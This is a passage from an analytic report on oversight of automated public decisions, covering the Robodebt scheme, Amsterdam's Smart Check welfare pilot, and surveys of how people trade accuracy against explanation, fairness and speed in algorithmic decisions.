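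Complaints that got through tended to lead to a correction only in the case concerned. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, quotes the Commission's finding that even suicides among people with alleged debts prompted no review of the system, though they may have prompted reviews of the individual cases.

Complaints follow a different pattern in child protection. Parents can object to an unnecessary investigation, but a young child whom the agency wrongly leaves in danger usually can't. In Colorado, families often never learn that someone reported them if the agency decides not to act. An agency that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about false positives in child protection, and would hear late about false positives in debt collection. The number of complaints wouldn't be a good guide to the number of errors in either case.

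### Seeing an error without the power to correct it

Taylor did what people expect of a human overseer. She looked at individual files, saw that the debts were wrong and understood why. In early 2016 she wrote that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", and in February 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. The Canberra Times reports that she retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded.

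In January 2017 another long-serving worker told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or their employers had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect, although it also introduced a manual check. These officers might have done extremely well on a test of error detection, but their scores would not have indicated how many wrong debts the department was going to send out.

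The Allegheny screeners had far more freedom, and the Colorado teams had complete discretion. The screeners could investigate a low-scoring family without approval. Even when they needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-scoring family, they did so about a third of the time. Their access to the correct records would have helped little if the county had forbidden them to act on what they found.

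The tribunal members could cancel a debt, but they could not change the method behind it. The law required officials to take proper account of the tribunal's decisions in later cases, yet the department neither appealed against them nor changed its practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them. The Ombudsman could examine the method, but he relied on the departments for information. His mistaken report did further harm, because ministers and officials used it to defend the scheme for the next two years.

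Some of the silence came from dishonesty, but much of it came from workplace culture. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015 and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct, but cleared the four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. SBS reports a separate finding that intimidating leaders had created a culture in which people often saw criticism as a way of delaying government policy.

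The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback on new programmes, and for managers to respond to it. That would help an agency whose leaders don't know about a problem but would want to know. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because senior people had already received warnings and, according to The Northern Daily Leader, the Commission found that the head of the department was uninterested in hearing about problems. Other recommendations depend less on the agency's goodwill, such as publishing important tribunal decisions, opening business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and considering a body with the power to audit automated decisions. An outside expert with access to the averaging rule could have found the flaw without seeing any case files.

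### A pilot in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to find out whether its algorithm did harm before relying on it. The city built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model was trained on historical data and used 15 pieces of information about an applicant, and an employee checked each application it selected. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether this way of working was better for its citizens, which meant judging its benefit as well as its accuracy.

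The city took more care than most. It spent years and hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, used outside consultants, tested extensively for bias and got feedback from welfare recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that the city allowed to follow the project. Asking recipients was sensible, because people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, as the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports.

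Amsterdam revised its welfare model after early tests showed bias, then tried the new version on real applications. Guo and Geiger (2025) investigated the result with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries the investigation, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective enough in the pilot. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project.

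The direction of the bias may have changed. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog post and a weaker source, describes a model that unfairly singled out migrants and men at first, and Dutch nationals and women later. This could happen if the city's correction suited past applicants but not new ones. For example, a common correction gives some groups' records more weight in training, but weights that are right for one set of applicants can be wrong for the next.

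No caseworker could have spotted such a bias from her own files. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest men and 15% of honest women. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, detecting the difference takes about 350 honest applicants of each sex. Someone also has to establish which applicants were honest, including those the model did not flag. A caseworker who investigates only flagged applications will find that some of the women were honest, but she can't tell whether the model flags honest women more often than honest men.

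The pilot shows that an agency can discover harm its staff would be unlikely to notice, if it decides beforehand what to measure and is willing to stop. It doesn't show that Amsterdam's caseworkers were unbiased, or that no model could have improved on them. Amsterdam could stop easily because Smart Check was still a trial when the results came in, whereas by the time complaints about Robodebt became impossible to ignore, the government had already told Parliament and the public how much money the scheme would save.

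## Do people want accuracy more in medicine than in courts and public services?

An agency that decides beforehand what to measure, as Amsterdam did, also has to decide how much each measure should count, and one way to do that is to ask the public. Most studies that have asked had people weigh accuracy against explanation. The most accurate systems are sometimes so complex that nobody can explain a particular output, so an agency may have to choose between a system that makes fewer errors and one whose outputs it can explain.

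The clearest sign that people weigh accuracy differently in medicine comes from 36 people in England who spent a week considering the question. Results from larger surveys are more mixed, partly because their questions differed.

### Two juries

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence from witnesses, discusses a policy question and votes on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two such juries, which met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who received £500 for the week. Their question was "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 members said they were not comfortable handing more decisions to fully automated systems.

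The jurors considered AI that would diagnose strokes, match donor kidneys to patients, shortlist job applicants, or assess offenders, including how likely they were to reoffend. In each scenario they chose between three automated systems:

- **System A** was less accurate than human experts, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- **System B** was as accurate as human experts. People could find out which facts mattered to its output, but not how they mattered.
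- **System C** was more accurate than human experts and came with no explanation.

The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system, and how many said it was very or fairly important for the person concerned to get an explanation.

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
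| System C (most accurate) | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Explanation important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

The organisers kept the accuracy levels consistent across the scenarios, so the votes probably reflect jurors' views of the decisions rather than of the systems. Even in criminal justice, though, 21 of the 36 jurors would not accept a system less accurate than a human expert in exchange for a full explanation. The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B.

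### What the jurors said

In the healthcare scenarios, jurors talked about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They saw little use for an explanation, because doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group said. Jurors still expected a doctor to give patients the news and answer questions, and they worried about who would be responsible for a fatal mistake.

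Jurors thought explanations were more useful outside healthcare. A rejected job applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias, and they were less worried about bias in the healthcare scenarios. The experiments on error detection provide only limited evidence that explanations help in this way.

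Some jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much outside healthcare. They didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and one juror wrote that accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. Both are doubts about the ground truth. If nobody can say who the right candidate was, it is hard to interpret a claim that a system picks the right candidate more often than an expert does, and it makes sense to give that claim less weight.

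Besides the small number of jurors, there are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The jurors discussed the scenarios together, so their votes are closer to the views of two groups than to 36 separate opinions. The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, whereas in the others they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts. The patient could well have drawn votes towards accuracy. But a rejected job applicant or a defendant might have drawn votes towards explanation, so matching the witnesses might not have narrowed the gap.

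### Explanations are popular until they cost something

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that each be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. In two larger samples, representative of each country, the average rating was 3.7, and people rated explanations about 1.5 points more important in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones.

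Parole differs from photo albums in many ways besides the stakes, so the researchers also varied the stakes within each of five uses: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and picking standby passengers for a flight. Explanations again mattered more to people when the stakes were high, and also when resources were scarce.

People wanted explanations almost regardless of how accurate a system was. When Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 Americans about systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, ratings of how much they wanted an explanation fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average stayed above 3.7 at every level.

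Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, required participants to trade accuracy against explainability, which the earlier ratings had not. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favored accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had led people to rate explanations as more important.

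The preference for accuracy was modest. Judging from the reported statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned towards explanation. The wording may also have strengthened the preference for accuracy, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made people value it more.

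The gap between ratings and choices can also explain a disagreement between doctors and jurors. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but the doctors weren't asked whether they would accept more errors in exchange for explanations.

### Can higher stakes raise the value of both?

A simple model can fit three results that seem to conflict. High stakes make people value explanations more, but also make them readier to give explanations up. Yet the juries leaned towards explanation in criminal justice, where the stakes are high.

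Suppose that a more accurate system is worth s × a to someone, and a more explainable one is worth s × e. Here s stands for the stakes, while a and e stand for how much accuracy and explanation matter in that kind of decision. She prefers the accurate system if a is larger than e, and the strength of her preference is

s × (a − e)

For vaccines, suppose accuracy (a) is worth 3 per unit of stakes and an explanation (e) is worth 2. If the stakes double from 1 to 2, the value of an explanation rises from 2 to 4, as in the ratings. Accuracy's lead over explanation also rises, from 1 to 2, as with the slider. For criminal justice, suppose a is 2 and e is 3. Doubling the stakes then doubles explanation's lead over accuracy.

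In this model, Nussberger and colleagues mostly changed s, whereas the jurors mostly responded to differences in a and e. Changing s also had a tiny effect. In the study with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one level of stakes and scarcity, Nussberger and colleagues describe the effects of both as extremely small. The slider studies can't show whether medicine differs from courts, because none of their five uses was a diagnosis or a court decision.

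The model is only a sketch, but it predicts that people who prioritize explanation over accuracy in a minor criminal case will do so even more firmly in a serious one. Neither study tested this. If people instead prioritized accuracy in the serious case, the stakes would matter more than the type of decision, and the model would not account for the juries' results.

### Skin cancer and burglary in Germany

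Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, tested whether a better algorithm gets more public support. Their 2,661 participants came from an online panel that reflected the German population. Some read about an algorithm that predicts where burglaries will happen, so police can watch those areas more closely. Others read about one that predicts who will get skin cancer, so doctors can screen those people more closely.

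The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to see examples of algorithms that caught between 5% and 15% of burglaries or cancers, and the other half to see examples that caught between 85% and 95%. Everyone then answered questions about whether they supported using such algorithms, and the researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 to 1.

Average support was 0.60 for the poor policing algorithms and 0.63 for the good ones. For the skin cancer algorithms, it was 0.64 and 0.66. A roughly ninefold improvement in performance hardly raised support in either field, and raised it no more in medicine than in policing.

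People's attitudes to the setting were better predictors of support. After adjustment for other differences, support was about 0.17 to 0.19 higher among people who gave security or health the greatest possible importance than among those who gave it the least. The equivalent difference for trust in the institutions in charge was 0.11 to 0.17. But few people are at these extremes. Judging by the spread of answers, a typical difference between two people in how important they found security would correspond to a difference in support of only about 0.03, the same as between the good and poor policing algorithms. The researchers did not assign trust or importance at random, so these may not be causes of support. For example, people who like new technology may also tend to trust institutions, although the researchers adjusted for fear of technology, which was the strongest predictor.

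The German survey is better evidence that people overlook an algorithm's performance when nobody draws their attention to it than that they don't care whether it works. The survey did not ask participants to consider performance when they answered, and its questions were about using algorithms in general rather than about the examples. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people had no frame of reference for what counts as good performance. The performance figures also gave only the share of real cases that the algorithms caught, not the number of false alarms, and many participants hurried through the introduction. In the juries, expert witnesses drew attention to performance, and the jurors had days to think about it.

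One difference between the two fields does resemble the juries' verdict. People who wanted more transparency from government were less supportive of the policing algorithm, but no less supportive of the medical one. Wenzelburger and colleagues think this may be because policing can interfere with people's liberty, which makes it more important to check how the state uses its power.

### Do people reject algorithms when outcomes are uncertain?

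People may also treat courts differently because it's harder to predict what a defendant will do than to read a scan. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people that support the idea that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. This makes a risky forecaster attractive, because an occasional perfect answer can make up for some very bad ones.

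Suppose, purely for illustration, that an algorithm's forecasts are always 4 points out, a person's are exactly right half the time and 10 points out the other half, and people's annoyance grows with the square root of the error. The algorithm is more accurate, with an average error of 4 points against the person's 5. But it causes more annoyance on average: √4 = 2, against (0 + √10) / 2, or about 1.6, for the person. In a predictable field, an algorithm can be almost exactly right every time, so there is nothing to gain by taking a chance on a person's forecast.

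If this is right, people who prefer a judge to a risk score may want accuracy as much as anyone else. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes them as willing to take risks for exceptional accuracy. Their mistake would be to insist on a perfect prediction in a field where nobody can reliably make one.

The theory doesn't explain the juries' choices very well, though. It's also uncertain whether a patient's body will reject a kidney, yet 33 of the 36 jurors wanted the most accurate system. And the jurors were choosing between three automated systems, whereas the theory is about when people prefer human judgement to an algorithm.

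### Decisions that feel moral

People may object to algorithms in some fields because of how they think algorithms decide. Dietvorst and Bartels found in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that people expect an algorithm to maximise, which means choosing whatever scores best on some fixed measure and ignoring everything else. They expect this less of a human employee.

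In one experiment, 706 Americans imagined that their health insurer had started using an algorithm for one of seven decisions. They rated how likely they would be to switch insurers on a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch). The average was 1.81 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements, and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Across the seven decisions, the more people felt that a decision involved their moral values, the more willing they were to switch.

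Doubts about accuracy probably don't fully explain why people prefer humans for some decisions. In two further experiments, 606 people considered six choices about who should get something, from shop coupons to a helicopter rescue in a flood. They were told that a human and an algorithm would be equally accurate, but they still preferred a human more strongly for the choices they considered more moral.

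Dietvorst and Bartels also tested whether people object to the way the decision is made. They told some participants that the employee or algorithm taking over decisions about medicines would be trained to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. This raised the average intention to switch from 2.10 to 2.66 for a human employee, but only from 2.91 to 3.08 for an algorithm, which fits the idea that people already assume an algorithm will decide this way. But an employee trained this way was still more acceptable than an algorithm, so people must have had other objections as well.

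These experiments didn't include courts, but they suggest that "medicine" is too broad a category. People may want a very accurate algorithm for reading scans but none at all for refusing to pay for a drug. The kidney scenario is harder to explain, because giving one patient a kidney means another goes without, and that sounds like the kind of moral choice people don't want to leave to a machine. Perhaps jurors saw it as a technical problem of matching organs to bodies. One called system C the fairest because it "shortlists on organ suitability alone". Jurors might have voted differently if the system had also weighed patients' ages or whether they had children.

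### Fairness and who decides now

If people wanted only accuracy from public decisions, they should consider the most accurate procedure the fairest. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested this with 1,598 Americans in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, a study from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. Each participant read about three decisions that depended on predictions: where police should search people for weapons (violent assaults), which students a school should admit (graduation), and where to settle refugees (employment).

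Participants also read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human who sees the algorithm's assessment and always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
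| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

People preferred a human who used an algorithm and also examined every case, although in school admissions they did not reliably prefer this to a human alone. They thought this combination was the most accurate, and that belief statistically accounted for much of its higher fairness ratings. It did not account for their dislike of the algorithm deciding on its own. They thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone (4.83 and 4.90 out of 7), but still considered it less fair. The researchers measured these beliefs about accuracy rather than varying them, so people who found a procedure fair may have assumed that it was accurate too.

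The three fields differed mainly in how fair people considered the human decision-maker. People rated a police officer deciding alone as much less fair than a school admissions board or an immigration officer, and no fairer than an algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

In a survey that compares fields, someone who welcomes an algorithm in policing may want less left to individual officers without caring especially about accuracy. Her answer depends on the realistic alternative, as any judgement of benefit should. The juries avoided this problem because jurors chose only between automated systems, although some mentioned the biases of human officers as a reason to prefer system C.

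### More accuracy, or less explanation?

The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. People can consider explanations very important, give them up for fewer errors when forced to choose, and ignore a performance figure when nobody asks them about it. The jurors also questioned experts for days before reaching their views, whereas participants in the Max Planck study spent about eight minutes on its scenarios. A jury is therefore a better guide than a survey to what people would want if they were well informed, though surveys better predict how people will react to news of an algorithm.

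But even the jury results don't quite show that people want accuracy more in medicine. A juror could vote for system C because she valued accuracy highly or because she had little use for an explanation. In the model above, her vote shows only that a is larger than e. The jurors' other answers suggest that e accounts for at least part of the difference, since only 10 of them considered an explanation important in the stroke scenario, compared with 26 in criminal justice. The German survey varied performance separately from explanation and found that it had about the same small effect in medicine as in policing. The evidence that people want explanations less in medicine is therefore stronger than the evidence that they want accuracy more.

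A study that varied accuracy and explanation independently, for a diagnosis, a bail hearing and a benefit claim, could separate their effects. The benefit claim would be especially useful because neither the juries nor the slider studies included one. New data would also be useful because all the studies described here collected theirs before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who now use AI every day may feel differently about its errors and explanations.

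Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not give people a right to an explanation of every AI decision whatever the context, since that could force hospitals to use less accurate systems than patients want. They add that accuracy and explanation don't always conflict, because a simple model sometimes performs as well as a complex one. Their findings informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to consider the context. However, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it was important for a kidney patient to receive an explanation, so a hospital that followed the majority would still have patients who wanted to know why someone else got the kidney.

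## How much accuracy will people give up for equal treatment or speed?

An agency may have to trade accuracy for equal treatment or speed, as well as for explanation. A system may make more errors if it gives men and women the same chance of a loan, or if it decides in a week instead of a month. In surveys, most people will give up a little accuracy for equality or speed. How much they will give up depends heavily on who answers and how researchers ask the question. In the studies that compared fields, the field made little difference.

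### Which algorithm is more discriminatory?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied what people mean when they call an algorithm unfair. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk to judge algorithms that predict crime and 100 to judge algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate overall. A chart showed ten people, their race and sex, what each algorithm predicted about them and what was actually true. Participants then chose the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why.

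After each answer, software chose the next pair to best reveal which of four fairness standards the participant was following. Identifying the standard with randomly chosen pairs would have taken at least 600 questions per person. The table shows how many participants clearly matched each standard.

| What should be equal across groups | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged (demographic parity) | 80% | 73% |
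| Share of predictions that are wrong | 0% | 3% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 0% |
| Share of real cases missed | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

*Demographic parity* requires an algorithm to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues had instead predicted that people would want equal false positive and false negative rates in crime prediction, because press reports about COMPAS had focused on those rates. They expected people to want equal accuracy in medicine, because of concern that medical research had mostly studied white men.

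An example shows how odd the result is. Suppose that four of five men and two of five women have skin cancer. Algorithm A misses one man and one woman, so it flags three men and one woman. Algorithm B misses two men, so it flags two men and two women. Both are right about eight people out of ten. By demographic parity, A is discriminatory because it flags 60% of the men and 20% of the women, while B is not because it flags 40% of each. But both of B's mistakes are about men. A perfect algorithm would flag four men and two women, so it would also fail demographic parity.

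Most participants therefore seem to have compared the algorithms' predictions for each group without checking whether they were right. One explained a choice by writing that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend". Another asked afterwards whether it is "discriminatory to predict correctly".

People may have done this because they believe in equal treatment of groups, or because predictions are easier to compare than errors. To test the second explanation, the researchers tried a version that calculated all four measures for the participants. Demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues call both results majorities, but 9 of 20 is not a majority. The samples are small, but some people might judge medical algorithms by their errors if someone else did the arithmetic.

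Another version removed demographic parity from the list of standards. About half of the participants then did not clearly match any remaining standard. Among the rest, the most common standard was equal false positive rates for crime (32% of all participants) and equal accuracy for cancer (28%). The researchers' predictions therefore described people's second choice better than their first.

People sometimes consider outcomes when they judge bias. *Artificial fairness?* reports an experiment on police decisions in which participants considered a decision less biased if it had turned out well. One good or bad result is much easier to take in than ten predictions by each of two algorithms.

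Also, 74% of the participants described themselves as liberal, compared with about a third of Americans. The two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so the participants' answers don't show how much accuracy they would have given up for demographic parity.

### Equality that helps nobody

In a separate survey, the same researchers did make people choose between accuracy and equality, by asking which of three algorithms was morally most desirable. The last two columns of the table convert the accuracy figures into errors.

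| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Women | Men | Errors per 1,000 women | Errors per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% | 110 | 10 |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% | 100 | 80 |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% | 140 | 140 |

Participants favoured accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high. They favoured it more for predicting skin cancer than for predicting how bad someone's flu would get, and more for deciding how long a defendant spends in prison than for setting bail.

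But the third algorithm is a strange way to represent equality, because it is worse for women than the first algorithm and much worse for men. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by harming the better-off group without helping the other. Only the second algorithm helps women. It makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 women than the first, but 70 more per 1,000 men.

Someone who chooses the third algorithm for flu but the first for cancer may simply be refusing to let more men and more women die to make the numbers equal. She might still accept a less accurate algorithm if it helped the group that the first one serves badly.

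The survey also can't show whether accuracy matters more in medicine than in courts, because it varied the stakes within each field, comparing cancer with flu and prison with bail.

The scenarios also differed in ways other than their stakes. Health professionals would use the cancer prediction, whereas patients would use the flu prediction to decide whether to see a doctor. The prison scenario described the harm of both kinds of error, including serious crimes that a longer sentence could have prevented, while the bail scenario mentioned only defendants who would have to post $2,000 unnecessarily. Participants may have wanted more accuracy for prison decisions partly because they had read about more ways they could go wrong.

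### The fairness people profess

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a larger survey that included a measure of fairness that didn't require levelling down. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of options at random to show how much each feature affects people's choices. About 9,000 Americans were each shown ten pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, and chose one from each pair. About half chose who should decide on release before trial, and the rest chose who should decide on bank loans.

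Participants saw three figures for each decision-maker: the rate of crime or default among people it released or lent to, and its false positive rates for white people and for minorities. A false positive was a low-risk person whom the decision-maker jailed or refused a loan. Participants read in the introduction that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about racial discrimination, but they had to work out the gap for themselves.

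The table shows, in percentage points, how much a rise in each figure changed the chance that someone chose a decision-maker. The last two columns show that effect multiplied by the full range of values in the survey.

| Figure that rises | Bail, per point | Loans, per point | Bail, full range | Loans, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −4.3 | −44 | −43 |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.8 | −3.6 | −32 | −36 |
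| False positive rate, white people | −0.6 | −2.6 | −24 | −26 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 | −8 | −8 |

Over the full range of error rates shown, the effects are nearly identical for loans and bail. But the rates ran from 0% to 10% for loans and from 10% to 50% for bail, so each percentage point seems to count about four times as much for loans. People may have judged each rate against the others they saw. If so, the results show their priorities within each field, but not whether they would tolerate more errors in one than in the other.

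Bansak and Paulson conclude that people cared most about the crime or default rate and least about fairness. Whether the crime or default rate comes first depends on how one counts. If the false positive rate rises by one point for everybody, a decision-maker on bail loses 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points of support, compared with 1.1 for a one-point rise in the crime rate. They acknowledge this problem, and also that the label "crime rate" may have sounded more alarming than "false positive rate".

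It is clearer that people give equality little weight. Suppose one judge wrongly jails 30% of low-risk defendants in both groups, and another wrongly jails 20% of white and 28% of minority defendants. The second judge treats the groups less equally but wrongly jails fewer low-risk defendants in each. By the figures in the table, her lower error rates add 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7.6 points to her support, and the 8-point gap between the groups subtracts only 1.6. People therefore reject levelling down, which would make the groups equal by treating both worse.

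People's stated priorities differed from those their choices suggested. When asked directly after the ten choices, 26% of participants in the bail scenario said that equal false positive rates mattered most, while 20% named low false positive rates. For loans, the shares were 24% and 18%. In their choices, however, participants in both scenarios gave much more weight to low rates than to equal ones. This pattern changed little when participants were grouped by the priority they had named.

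Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought was expected of them. People could also have ignored the gap because it took effort to calculate, but that seems less likely because participants who spent longer on the survey, and those with a college degree, gave the gap no more weight than others did.

Alternatively, the measure may have missed some of what people mean by fairness. It treats a gap as equally unfair whichever group it favours. But participants, especially those who were Democrats or not white, gave more weight to errors about minorities than to the same errors about white people. Someone could sincerely consider it fair to reduce wrongful detentions of minority defendants, though the survey counted that as a preference for low error rates.

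These results are compatible with the 2019 experiment. A person can think an algorithm discriminates because it flags more men than women, and still prefer it to one that makes more mistakes. Asking people which of two equally accurate algorithms is more discriminatory cannot show this preference.

The field did affect how people felt about algorithms themselves. When people chose between a human and an algorithm that performed equally well on average, they chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often for bail decisions and 4.3 points more often for loan decisions. A bail algorithm was as popular as the human only if its decisions led to a crime rate about eight points lower. Closing even the largest possible racial gap would not have made the algorithm as popular.

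### When equality does help someone

Equal treatment can also help the group that an algorithm treats badly, while making the algorithm less accurate. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example. A bank considers ten loan applicants from an advantaged group and ten from a disadvantaged group, and lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 55%. It approves five of the six people in the first group who would repay, but only three of the five in the second. Six of its 20 decisions are wrong, so it is 70% accurate.

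If the bank lowers the threshold to 30% for everyone, it approves four of the five good borrowers in the second group, which is close to the rate in the first. But it also lends to more people who won't repay, so it makes nine mistakes and its accuracy falls to 55%. If it lowers the threshold only for the disadvantaged group, it makes seven mistakes and its accuracy is 65%. Accuracy falls much less this way, but the bank would be treating people differently because of their group, which may be illegal.

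In a conjoint experiment in August 2023, 1,975 American adults chose between an "equal treatment" algorithm, which ignored people's group, and a less accurate "equal impact" algorithm, which reduced the gap in errors between groups. Each person considered four cases about loans, four about insurance and four about healthcare. A follow-up with 594 people covered only loans and gave numbers of people instead of percentages. The table shows how often people chose equal impact for each drop in accuracy.

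| Accuracy lost (percentage points) | First experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 83% |
| 5 | 65% | 68% |
| 10 | 56% | 38% |
| 15 | – | 15% |
| 20 | 39% | – |

(The follow-up's main analysis leaves out a loss of 20 points because of a misprint in the survey.)

Most people would give up five points of accuracy for equal impact. A majority would give up ten points in the first experiment, but not in the follow-up. The samples differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but people may be less willing to give up accuracy once they can picture what losing it means. In the follow-up, the share choosing equal impact rose from 29% when the gap in wrongful refusals between men and women was 4 points to 73% when it was 20 points.

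In the follow-up, the bank also bore the cost of equality. In the version with the largest gap, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15% of both. If there are as many qualified men as women, both algorithms wrongly refuse the same number of people, so the lost accuracy must come from extra loans to people who won't repay. Participants may not have worked this out, though the survey told them that accuracy was tied to repayment and profit. They might give up less accuracy in medicine, where patients would bear the extra errors.

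In the first experiment, though, people treated healthcare much like the other fields. They chose equal impact in 54.8% of loan cases, 53.9% of insurance cases and 51.9% of healthcare cases. The lower figure for healthcare slightly supports the idea that people want accuracy more in medicine, but it is at most three percentage points below the others. Losing accuracy also affected people's choices about equally in all three fields.

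Severe consequences made people three points more likely to choose equal impact, the reverse of what Srivastava and colleagues found. One explanation is that the equal option in this study helped some people. If a wrongful refusal can lead to eviction, there is more reason both to avoid errors overall and to stop them falling mainly on one group. In the earlier survey, the equal algorithm made more errors about both groups, so higher stakes could only make it look worse.

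The largest differences were between people rather than between domains. After adjustment, Democrats had a 66% chance of choosing equal impact and Republicans a 33% chance, a gap more than ten times as large as the one between loans and healthcare. If an agency asks the public how much accuracy to trade for equality, the average will therefore combine quite different answers from Democrats and Republicans.

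### Hiring and bail

The field may affect who disagrees as well as how much. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants in total, one about choosing job applicants for interview and the other about bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated people alike whatever their group, others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups among people with similar records (which the researchers call affirmative), and others about one that favoured historically privileged groups.

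People of every political leaning and background liked the algorithm that treated everyone alike and disliked the one that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the affirmative one. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as discrimination. In bail decisions, participants from racial minorities rated it as highly as equal treatment, while those from the dominant racial group rated it as badly as discrimination.

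Lima and colleagues attribute these disagreements partly to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. They suggest that debates about criminal justice focus on race, while those about hiring involve several kinds of disadvantage. Telling participants that the field had a history of injustice did not change their views of affirmative algorithms.

The descriptions didn't include accuracy, so the two experiments don't show how much of it people would give up for an affirmative algorithm. But they do suggest that people disagree about what "equal treatment" means. Some think it rules out any preference for a disadvantaged group, while others think it allows one. Asking how much accuracy the public would give up for "fairness" is likely to produce an average across people who mean different things by the word.

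### A week sooner, with more wrongful refusals

A slow decision can harm someone waiting for welfare benefits, even if it is right. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how they would balance speed against wrongful refusals.

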